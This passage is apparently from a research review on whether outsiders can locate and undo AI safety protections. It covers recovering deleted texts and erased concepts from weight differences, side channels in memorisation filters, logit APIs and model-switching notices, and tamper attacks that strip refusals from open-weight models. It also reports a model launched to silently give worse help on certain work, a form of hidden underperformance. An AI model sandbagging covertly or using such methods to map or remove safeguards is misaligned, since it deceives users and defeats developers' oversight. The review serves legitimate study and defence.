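gain = I(membership; outputs of both versions) − I(membership; outputs of one version)

The gain can't be negative, since the attacker can always ignore the second version. Xue and colleagues state that the gain is positive exactly when unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently for training items and unseen ones.

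If training items and unseen ones change differently, that is a good reason to expect a leak, but the later version's output must also contain something that the attacker can't predict from the earlier one's. Suppose the later version always gave the correct label exactly half the probability that the earlier one did. Training items would change more than unseen ones because their probabilities started higher, but an attacker could calculate the later output from the earlier one and would learn nothing new.

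Xue and colleagues removed 5 per cent of an image classifier's training data and estimated how this affected its predictions for other images. Predictions for the retained training images were mostly stable, while those for unseen images changed more. They suggest that the model had memorised the retained images and so relied less on the deleted ones to classify them.

The attacker in this scenario can be the person who asks for a deletion. They could have their own data removed, query the model before and after, and use the difference to learn whether a neighbour's data is in the training set. The neighbour hasn't asked for a deletion and may not know that the model changed.

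### Text recovered from two sets of weights

Weights give an attacker more to compare than outputs do. Output probabilities describe the model's answer to one input at a time, so the attacker has to choose inputs that show the change. The difference between the two sets of weights contains the whole modification, even if the attacker doesn't know what it was about.

Du and colleagues used this difference to reconstruct a deleted text. Their attacker had the weights from before and after unlearning and knew the unlearning method. Each model had trained on 1,000 comments and then unlearned one. When the method was gradient ascent, the attack recovered more than 80 per cent of the deleted comment's words from Pythia-1.4B and about 40 per cent from OPT-1.3B, a model of similar size.

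The gap between the two models is larger for word order. The attack recovered 58 to 67 per cent of pairs of neighbouring words from Pythia, but only 10 to 18 per cent from OPT, so the OPT reconstructions were mostly jumbled. Even a jumbled list of words could reveal a name or an illness. But a single short comment is the easiest case, because nothing else contributes to the difference in weights.

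*TRACE* describes a stronger attack on models that generate text. The attacker has the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but none of the deleted material. The attack measures which tokens' stored vectors changed during unlearning and how much less predictable a passage became to the model. In a test on LLaMA2-7B, which used gradient ascent to remove TOFU texts in ten batches of eight, the attack recovered 76 of the 80 deleted texts (95 per cent) exactly.

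The rate for the same model was between 90 and 96 per cent across six unlearning methods, including NPO, so the result does not depend on gradient ascent. Smaller models leaked less. With gradient ascent, the rate was 79 per cent for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 68 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Removing more texts at once also reduced leakage, but even with 128 in a batch, the attack recovered 71 per cent of them exactly from LLaMA2-7B.

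In a separate test, the attacker could see the two versions' token probabilities but not their weights. The test used NPO to delete MUSE news sentences from TinyLlama. Overlap in the table is the average share of a deleted text's words that appear in the right order in the best reconstruction.

| Passes through the training data | Overlap with weights | Overlap with probabilities only | Exact with weights | Exact with probabilities only |
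|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 76% | 55% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 84% | 58% |

The number of training passes affects recovery about as much as the type of access does. Someone with only the probabilities from a model trained for six passes did slightly better at exact recovery than someone with the weights of a model trained for four. These models were trained on a few thousand short texts several times, whereas a large model may be trained on most of its texts only once or a few times. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies to material that the model had learned thoroughly.

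The scores also leave out false reconstructions. The attack was designed to produce more distinct texts than the developer had deleted, and the evaluation scored only the best match for each deleted text. A real attacker would get a list of plausible passages without knowing which ones were right. In the published examples, though, many of the wrong entries were copies of other deleted texts, so they would still show the attacker some of what was deleted.

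Full retraining gave much better protection. With four training passes, the attack recovered 5 per cent of the texts exactly after retraining, compared with 51 per cent after NPO. Du and colleagues' attacker did best against a retrained model, but it already had the text and needed only a large gap between the two scores for it. The *TRACE* attacker has to find the text first, and retraining makes this harder because it changes the weights for many reasons besides the deleted text. An approximate method changes them mainly because of that text.

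The attack also did well on longer passages. On 512-token biomedical texts from WMDP, its output overlapped more with the deleted passage than the output of Wu and colleagues' method did, even though their method was given the first ten words and this one was given none. Those texts came from the part of WMDP that represents safe knowledge, so the test does not directly measure whether the attack can recover hazardous instructions.

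The attack may still work on a compressed copy of the modified model. Compressing LLaMA2-7B to 4 bits per weight after NPO left exact recovery on MUSE unchanged at 95 per cent. Among the defences *TRACE* tested, further fine-tuning weakened the attack but didn't stop it. *TRACE* did not test methods that suppress an output without trying to remove the knowledge, so its results can't be applied to refusal training.

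### Naming erased concepts in image and video models

A company that publishes an image generator can edit the weights so that the model no longer generates certain objects or artists' styles, and it may not disclose which ones. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, an attack meant to identify the blocked concepts. TRACER is separate from *TRACE*.

The attacker has the weights of both the public base model and the edited one, and a list of words that includes the erased concepts. TRACER measures how well each word's internal representation accounts for the change in the weights. It doesn't generate images, and the attacker doesn't need to know how many concepts were erased or which method erased them.

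A result counted as correct only if TRACER named every erased concept and no others. For objects, it was correct for 94 to 100 per cent of the edited image models in each setting. The tests covered three base models and more than a dozen erasure methods, with up to 20 objects erased at once. The range was 92 to 100 per cent for artists' styles and 90 to 100 per cent for objects in video generators.

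Comparing the two models' pictures worked much less well. Deng and colleagues generated pictures of each candidate object with both models and ranked the candidates by how much less recognisable they had become. When five objects had been erased and the attacker knew the number, this ranking found between 16 and 52 per cent of them, depending on the erasure method, while TRACER found all of them. Erasing one object often makes pictures of related objects worse too, so a bad picture doesn't show which object the developer meant to remove.

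The word list makes the task easier. For objects, it contained the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the erased objects came from the same collection. An attacker whose list omitted an obscure artist would not find that artist. Deng and colleagues describe a way to build phrases of up to three words, but this only partly removes the need for a good list.

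TRACER also always returns at least one concept, even if the publisher erased nothing. Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the publisher has erased something, and they report no tests on ordinary fine-tuned models.

Deng and colleagues open with the example of a company that removes a small group of people from a model for privacy reasons. The base model can still draw these people, but it can draw many others too, so only comparing it with the changed model reveals whom the company chose to protect. The researchers left faces out of their experiments because the available removal methods also damaged the model's other pictures, so the weights no longer reflected only the intended change.

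### Weight comparison as an auditing tool

Auditors can use the same kind of comparison to find out what a developer has done to a model. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan compared the weights of fine-tuned language models with those of their base models. They then measured how strongly the model's activations on a prompt lined up with the main directions in which the weights had changed. For models that had undergone unlearning, this method detected prompts about the erased topics with up to 95 per cent accuracy.

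They also applied the method to open commercial models and found subjects that the developers had emphasised in training, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They suggest using it to audit models before release. The method doesn't require the developer's training data, which companies rarely publish, and this would help attackers as well as auditors.

A second 2025 study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, compared activations. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on narrow material, such as documents asserting a false fact, and measured how the models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text differed from the base models'. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than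 one that could only question the models.

This resembles the finding by Chen, Pal and colleagues that unlearning leaves a trace in answers to unrelated questions. When the base model is available for comparison, the trace can also reveal the subject of the training. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied models that had learned something new, and did not test unlearning or ordinary refusal training. The trace also mostly disappeared when they mixed more varied text into the training data. A protection that a company adds during broad safety training may therefore be much harder to identify from its trace than one added separately.

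### What is lost without the earlier version

The attacks differ in what else they need, and in how much of the result depends on the earlier version.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result with only the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a deleted record (Chen and colleagues) | Probabilities from both versions, the record, similar data | Not tested |
| Completing a deleted text (Wu and colleagues) | Token probabilities from both versions, the first half of the text | 0.4 to 1.3% recovered exactly |
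| Recognising retained images (Fu and colleagues) | Probabilities from both versions, the labelled image, similar data | 83 or 86% recognised on TinyImageNet |
| Reconstructing deleted texts (*TRACE*) | Both sets of weights, or token probabilities from both versions | The attack cannot run |
| Naming erased concepts (Deng and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, a word list that includes the concepts | The attack cannot run |

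Completing a deleted text depends almost entirely on having the earlier version. Llama2-7B's score on MUSE fell from 43.8 per cent with both versions to 1.3 per cent with the later one alone. Recognising retained images depends much less on the earlier version, because the later version was also trained on those images. The table gives two figures for the image test because two tables in the paper disagree.

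For reconstruction, *TRACE* includes a simpler search that ranks passages only by how predictable they are to the earlier version. It recovered 29 per cent of the TOFU texts, compared with 95 per cent for the full attack in the same test. But the simpler search seems to have kept the list of tokens whose vectors had changed, which comes from comparing the weights, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker would do with the earlier version alone.

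An attacker who already has a candidate text does not always need the earlier version of the model. Du and colleagues also tested unlearned models on their own, using a method that, like U-LiRA, relies on many comparison models. In the worst case, it identified more than 70 per cent of the unlearned texts, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The researchers had deliberately given these texts wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them, so ordinary texts should be harder to find.

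## What a hosted service reveals besides its answers

The attacks that recovered the most in the previous section needed two sets of weights, which customers of a hosted service never get. A hosted service may also have protections outside the model. The company may check a request before the model receives it, block an answer before it reaches the customer, or send the request to a different model. Sometimes these measures are the only protection, and nothing in the weights reflects them.

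The extra parts can also leak information through a side channel, which is anything a system reveals by how it works, apart from its intended answer. Researchers have measured side channels that expose training data, other customers' requests and details of a model's architecture. We mostly have to infer whether outsiders could use them to map a safety protection.

### Filters that block memorised text

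GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an optional filter that blocks output matching its training data, to stop it from copying other people's code. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter also lets outsiders find out what the training data contains.

If the filter works perfectly, a text the system produces can't have been in the training data. In the first section's terms, the likelihood ratio for membership is exactly 0, which an attack based on a model's confidence can't achieve. A text the system doesn't produce is harder to interpret, because the model might have been unlikely to write it anyway. When users can turn the filter off, as with Copilot, they can see what the model would have written and whether the filter changed it. For filters that are always on, Debenedetti and colleagues found a way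 to rule out, with high confidence, that the model was just unlikely to write the text.

Researchers tested Copilot on code added to tqdm, a popular open-source project, on different dates. With Copilot's filter on, it could produce all the sampled code from after October 2021, but the filter blocked much of the older code. The researchers concluded that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021, the same date as for other OpenAI models of the time. The attack succeeded even though GitHub had not published how the filter worked.

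Another experiment shows that the filter alone can leak secrets. The researchers simulated a filter on GPT-Neo, an open language model, that blocked any 20-token sequence from the training data. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list but never trained the model on them. An attacker who knew only the standard opening line of a key file recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as expected if the secrets were in the filter.

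The attack judged more than 99.9 per cent of candidate tokens correctly, but it had over 10,000 candidates at each step, so it still produced false alarms that increased the number of queries.

More careful training would not close this channel. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much a model can reveal about any one record, but its guarantee doesn't cover a filter the company adds later that contains an exact list of the training data.

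Filters that guard against attacks can also leak what other users have sent. Some attackers send a classifier many slightly different images to find one that fools it. One published defence keeps a fingerprint of every image from every user and rejects any new image that is close to an earlier one. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this defence with 1,000 images that other users had sent and 1,000 that they had not, and the rejections correctly revealed whether each image had been sent. Keeping separate records for each user would stop the leak, but attackers could then avoid the defence by opening several accounts.

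These experiments measured leaks of private data, and none tried to map a safety protection. Outsiders could plausibly do so, since Au and colleagues identified forgotten topics from refusals alone. But a filter against dangerous requests is more likely to be a topic classifier than a list of exact texts. Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, so a single block from one is much weaker evidence than a block from a memorisation filter.

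### What token probabilities disclosed in 2024

In March 2024, two research groups independently showed that the token probabilities of hosted models reveal part of the models' internal structure (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*; Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*).

Both rely on the last step of a language model's computation. The network summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, x, and a matrix W turns this list into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

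z = Wx

The vocabulary is much larger than d, the number of entries in the model's final hidden vector x. In a hypothetical model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, every list of five logits is a weighted sum of the same two lists, and x determines the weights. Someone who collects enough complete outputs will find that each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of outputs needed is d. The pattern still holds after the logits are converted to probabilities.

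Hosted services showed customers the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. But some also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias, and customers could combine the two features to recover the probabilities of all tokens.

Carlini and colleagues found the value of d for five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that their values were correct. The value was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models. For under $20, the researchers also recovered the whole last layer of those two models, up to a transformation that the outputs can't determine. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the value for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

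Finlayson and colleagues estimated that value as 4,096. Their measurements gave a figure between 4,600 and 4,650, but they assumed that errors had inflated it and that the true value was a power of two.

The last layer is only a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. This limits what the attack could reveal about a protection such as RMU, which acts on an earlier layer.

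Finlayson and colleagues' other finding has more to do with detecting modifications. The set of outputs that W allows is a signature of one particular version of a model. They took an output from one saved stage in the training of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that it fitted that stage but not the stages just before and after. They then worked out what a customer could infer from changes in a hosted model:

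| What has changed since the last check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| The logits, but not the set of possible outputs | A new hidden instruction, or further training that left W alone |
| The set of possible outputs, in a limited way typical of LoRA | A LoRA update |
| The set of possible outputs | Full fine-tuning |

The Pythia test supports the idea of a signature, but most of the table is based on reasoning, not tests, and the researchers left an efficient way of recognising LoRA updates to future work. Even if every row is right, a customer would learn only that the company had changed the model and roughly how. The customer couldn't tell from the table what the change was about, and it might have nothing to do with safety. Neither 2024 paper tested a safety protection.

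Newer work suggests that top probabilities can also contain information that the answer leaves out. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three open models and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained simple classifiers on the top logits for the one-word answer. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected what affected the answer, such as blur. Longer lists of logits also revealed details that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the size and material of a blue sphere. A long list might similarly contain traces of knowledge missing from a refusal, but this is an inference from an experiment with pictures.

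### What providers changed and what they expose now

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Their paper suggests, as one defence, stopping customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias would prevent the attack, but some customers use that feature to block unwanted words.

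Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the set of possible outputs from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $400 to $2,700 if the service provided probabilities, depending on how the service behaved, and about $16,000 if it didn't. They still argued that companies should keep offering probabilities, because customers could use them to catch unannounced changes to a model.

Companies mostly withhold or restrict log-probabilities for their most capable models. Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude don't provide them, as the first section described. OpenAI's support depends on the model. Its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists logit bias and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, with a warning that support varies. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched reasoning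 off.

Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an attack that needs probabilities has a better chance against these models. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol or, according to a separate OpenAI guide, in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that many leading services expose the top 20 logits, but this is no longer true of OpenAI's strongest models.

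The attacks of 2024 may not be the main reason for the change. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that none of the company's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, has offered log-probabilities.

OpenAI also guards against a leak that doesn't involve probabilities. When an answer arrives a few words at a time, encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece. By default, OpenAI adds random characters to even out the sizes, as a mitigation for "certain side-channel attacks". This protects customers from someone watching the network, who might guess from the sizes that an answer was a short refusal, but that is also an inference.

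### Switching to another model

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Signs of acute distress would trigger the routing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

By the end of the month OpenAI was testing a broader version. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that it decided separately for each message. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. According to The Decoder, users identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that doesn't appear in Turley's statement. They had found one component of the protection, but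 not the full range of messages that trigger it.

Anthropic went further by promising to tell users whenever a different model answered their request. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate classifiers would check requests to Fable 5, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any they flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests, and that they would cover most biology and chemistry for the time being.

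Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected organisations with some of the safeguards lifted. The difference between the two products is therefore outside the weights, so even someone with both sets of weights could not find those safeguards by comparing them.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, from autumn 2026, describes how switching works now. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a stop reason instead, unless they have set up automatic switching. The list of topics now includes some tasks in developing advanced language models.

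At launch Anthropic handled those tasks differently. According to a passage Silicon Canals found in the system card, the technical document that accompanied the release, Fable 5 would silently give worse help when it detected such work, without switching models or showing a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers and developers protested within hours and that Anthropic reversed the policy. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden measure as a defence against distillation. It reported that the company apologised and that researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations of the model.

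An outsider would need output statistics to detect a protection that silently degrades answers. Anyone could read about the policy in the system card, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the policy or an ordinary mistake had caused it. They would have had to compare many answers, much as Ashok and colleagues' detector compared stories. A visible notice makes this comparison unnecessary.

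### When a notice becomes a leak

A leak gives outsiders information that the company meant to withhold. Anthropic publishes its list of restricted topics, so a user who asks for malware and gets a notice learns little that wasn't already public. The user also learns which model wrote the answer and can report a mistaken block.

The published list doesn't include the exact boundaries, though. Each notice shows that a particular request is restricted, and many notices together could reveal more than Anthropic intended. WinBuzzer mentions the drawback that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

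A notice that a request was blocked reveals more when the safeguard is narrow. A hypothetical broad classifier blocks 95 per cent of questions about making dangerous viruses and 80 per cent of ordinary biology questions. A block then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so it barely helps show which questions the company considers dangerous. If a narrower classifier still blocks 95 per cent of the virus questions but only 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, the ratio rises to 95. Anthropic wants to narrow its classifiers so that they block fewer harmless requests, but this would also make each notice more informative.

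Some features of the service make mapping harder. The classifiers check files, search results and Claude's memory as well as the user's message, so the user can't always tell which text caused a block. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. And it charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights faces none of these obstacles.

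Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way past the classifiers. That testing was about bypassing the classifiers, and an attacker might still be able to map what they block without getting past them. Neither Anthropic's pages nor OpenAI's include a measurement of how much an outsider could reconstruct from the switches, so it remains an inference that they could be used this way.

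An open notice would immediately reveal the protected topic if that topic were itself a secret, such as the patient's HIV treatment in the earlier example of the clinic's chatbot.

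## Whether finding a protection helps to remove it

An attacker who has located a protection still has to undo it. Customers of a hosted service can't change the model's weights, so they can't remove a protection even if they know what it covers. People who have the weights can often weaken a protection without knowing which inputs it covers. Finding the protected inputs should therefore be most useful to an attacker who has the weights but doesn't already know what the developer hid.

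There is good evidence that attackers who have a model's weights can often remove a protection without knowing where it is. How much this knowledge helps attackers who do need it is mostly a matter of argument, because no published experiment seems to have compared attackers who have it with attackers who don't.

### Customers without the weights

A customer who can't remove a protection may still get past it by asking differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 30 well-known people or to refuse questions about them. The researchers then asked the copies about ten of these people and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained in the right order.

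The original model scored 0.79. Refusal training lowered the score to 0.46, but changing only the text of the prompt raised it back to between 0.78 and 0.81, depending on the method. The model still had the knowledge, and a customer could have reached it. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.27, and changing the prompt lowered it further. Methods that needed access to the weights raised the score to 0.54 at most.

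These comparisons mean little if the unlearning didn't work. In the same tests, a copy trained with NPO scored 0.87 before any recovery attempt, which is higher than the original model's score, so it had no lost knowledge to recover.

Some companies also let customers train a hosted model on their own data, which gives them more control over the model than ordinary users have, but less than people who have the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that the company runs this training, so it can add safeguards during training or repair the model afterwards. But they also cite research in which harmful training data got past the company's checks.

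### Suppressed and erased knowledge

A protection that only suppresses knowledge leaves it in the weights, and a little more training may bring it back. If the protection erases the knowledge, someone has to teach it to the model again.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tried to tell these cases apart. They measured a model's accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after a brief retraining, which used no more text than the developer had asked the model to forget. They then compared two differences:

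initial loss = accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning

lasting loss = accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after retraining

Forgetting is reversible if the lasting loss on the protected texts is close to zero, and irreversible if it remains large. It is catastrophic if unlearning also causes a large initial loss on the retain set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

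The main tests used Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and made it forget scientific abstracts and computer code. A single removal request lowered accuracy on the protected texts, but retraining restored it to about 77 per cent with two of the methods, compared with 78.9 per cent originally. The results varied much more when the model processed many requests in a row. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining.

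| Unlearning method | Protected texts | Retain set | Retrained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | Protected texts |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | Protected texts |
| Selective method | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 | Unrelated texts |

Both gradient ascent models seemed ruined after unlearning, but one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. A developer who checked only the accuracy after unlearning could not have predicted this difference. In a separate test of repeated removal, RMU, the method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, lowered accuracy on the protected texts to 22.1 per cent, and retraining raised it to 78.5 per cent.

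The selective method changes only the weights that matter most for the protected texts. Xu and colleagues call its result seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic, but the model also lost 14 points on the retain set. They retrained it only on unrelated texts or part of the retain set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the protected texts had restored performance. The selective method may therefore stop only attackers who don't have those texts.

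Some of the recovery may also be new learning, since the researchers often retrained the model on the same texts they used to test it. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen those texts would show how much a model could learn from the retraining alone. Xu and colleagues had no such model to compare with because, as they point out, retraining a language model from scratch is too expensive for most studies.

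One internal measurement did help predict recovery. It was the distance that unlearning had moved each layer's average activations along the two main directions of variation in the original model, averaged over the layers. This average was about 12 for the gradient ascent model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

The scale differs between models. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters recovered well from a distance of 40, while a Llama-3 model with 8 billion regained less than half of its lost accuracy after a distance of 1.3. A developer could use the measurement to compare settings on one model, but there is no general threshold at which knowledge counts as erased.

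### What remains in the hidden features

In an image classifier, it is easier to see where suppressed knowledge can remain. As in a language model, the last layer gives each class k a score, wₖ · h, where h is the list of numbers from the layer before, called features, and wₖ is that class's weights. In a fully trained classifier, wₖ points in nearly the same direction as μₖ, the average features of pictures in class k, so those pictures get a high score for that class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, worked out what gradient ascent does if only the last layer changes. The weights for the removed class turn around:

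wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ

where γ is between 0 and 1. A typical picture from the removed class then gets a score of −(1 − γ)‖μₖ‖², which is negative. The classifier stops choosing that class, but the features still separate its pictures from the others.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that changing the last layer can be enough to remove a class. With random relabelling on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero whether they changed the whole network or only the last layer. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 93 per cent in both cases.

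To find out what the features still contained, they kept them fixed and trained a new last layer on all the classes, including the removed ones. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the removed classes, first with the model's own last layer and then with the new one. Tiny-ImageNet is a larger collection of small photographs.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class removed | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes removed |
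|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 / 94.0 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 / 92.5 | 1.0 / 57.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 / 67.1 | 0.0 / 54.7 |
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0 / 77.4 | 0.0 / 30.4 |

Random relabelling seems to have erased almost nothing from the CIFAR-10 features. But a new last layer also recognised 77 per cent of the removed pictures when it used features from a model retrained without that class. Features learned from cats and lorries help to recognise ships. So only accuracy above 77 per cent suggests that a method left knowledge behind, and by this standard gradient ascent left none on CIFAR-10. The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence of suppression, because both methods left accuracy far above the retrained model's 30 per cent.

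Training the new layer requires labelled pictures of the removed class, so anyone who can do it already knows which class the developer removed. The experiment shows that the information survived, but not that an attacker without that knowledge could recover it.

Gao and colleagues also propose tying the last layer's weights to the average features, so that unlearning has to change the features themselves. With one unlearning method, this reduced the new layer's accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class from 85 to 31 per cent and left accuracy on the other classes at about 92 per cent. With random relabelling, though, the model itself forgot very little and still recognised 81 per cent of the removed pictures.

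Unlearning methods for language models also differ in how much they change a model internally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how much 12 of them altered the sensitivity of the model's loss to small changes in its weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU altered that sensitivity by 7.1 per cent for hazardous texts, 6.0 per cent for harmless texts from the same fields and 0.2 per cent for general text. Three other methods altered it by less than 0.1 per cent for the hazardous texts.

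A small change makes erasure less plausible, though it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there. The RMU figures also suggest that a map based on this measurement could show which field RMU changed but could barely separate the hazardous part from the rest, because the difference between 7.1 and 6.0 per cent is within the margin of error.

### Protections built to resist tampering

Because protections are often reversible, researchers have tried to build ones that survive further training. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the models complied. To avoid counting models that complied but had lost their abilities, they excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10 per cent.

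At least one attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist misuse or tampering. These are the highest scores from many attempts on each model, so an attacker with a single attempt would usually raise the score less.

The attacks targeted refusal in general, so the attacker didn't need to know which topics each developer had protected. Some ordinary adaptations also weaken refusals, even when the person training the model doesn't intend it. This is the best evidence that people with the weights can often remove protections without first finding them.

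Developers' own tests may make protections look stronger than they are. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without texts on biology topics that could help people cause harm. Their general abilities were unaffected, and their hazardous knowledge stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens.

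Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing a protection added after training. But computation is now cheap, and they estimate that reversing the filtering in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100 if the attacker had suitable training data and the skill to use it.

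The paper's own experiments used protein models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and their training data left out viral proteins. In all but the smallest models, this worsened predictions about viral proteins but barely changed predictions about other proteins. The effect grew with model size, mainly because larger unfiltered models had learned much more about viruses.

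Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and used less than half a per cent of the original training computation. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models better, though Maiwald and colleagues didn't test any above 3 billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted viral sequences and the effects of mutations, not whether someone could use them to design a dangerous virus.

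To undo filtering, unlike suppression, an attacker has to supply the material the model never learned, and so has to know what is missing. Finding out what was filtered is therefore more useful, in principle, than locating a protection that further training on almost anything can undo. But developers often publish this information themselves. Maiwald and colleagues give the examples of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models whose developers have said which kinds of viral data they left out.

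### What a map would add

Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a map helps to remove a protection. They retrained copies of a Yi-6B model, each on different material, after repeated unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the protected texts to zero. The table shows the accuracy each copy regained, compared with 78.9 per cent before unlearning. The amount of retraining text is given as a percentage of the amount removed.

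| Amount of retraining text | Protected texts | Retain-set texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Only the protected texts helped when the amount of text was small, but the other material also worked when there was more of it. Texts from the retain set restored accuracy to about 76 per cent, though the researchers needed roughly three times as much text as they did with the protected texts. An attacker who had the protected texts would have saved some work, but others could still have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

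The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a map. A map might give an attacker the name of a topic, but these copies trained on the protected texts, and anyone who has those texts doesn't need the model to reproduce them. This model had also stopped working on everything, including the retain set, so some of what it regained from unrelated texts was probably a general ability to write English and code, which would raise its accuracy on any abstract or program. Prompts and compression had recovered knowledge from other unlearned models but recovered almost nothing from this one.

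How much a map saves also depends on whether the attacker has to work on one topic at a time. Suppose a developer has hidden one topic out of 1,000, and each attempt to recover a topic costs $50. A map would reduce the average number of attempts from about 500 to one, and the average cost from about $25,000 to $50. But the map would save nothing if a single general attack weakened the protection on all topics.

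The attacker's purpose also matters. Someone who wants a model's help with a dangerous virus already knows what to ask about. An attacker trying to learn whose records a hospital removed doesn't know the names in advance, but may want only the names and so have no need to undo the removal.

Deng and colleagues developed TRACER, an attack that identifies the concepts erased from an image generator. They argue that knowing these concepts lets an attacker focus later attacks on what the publisher tried to suppress, and they point out that existing attacks on erased concepts assume the attacker already knows the target. Their argument is reasonable, but their experiments measure only whether TRACER finds the right concepts, not whether finding them makes the concepts easier to recover.

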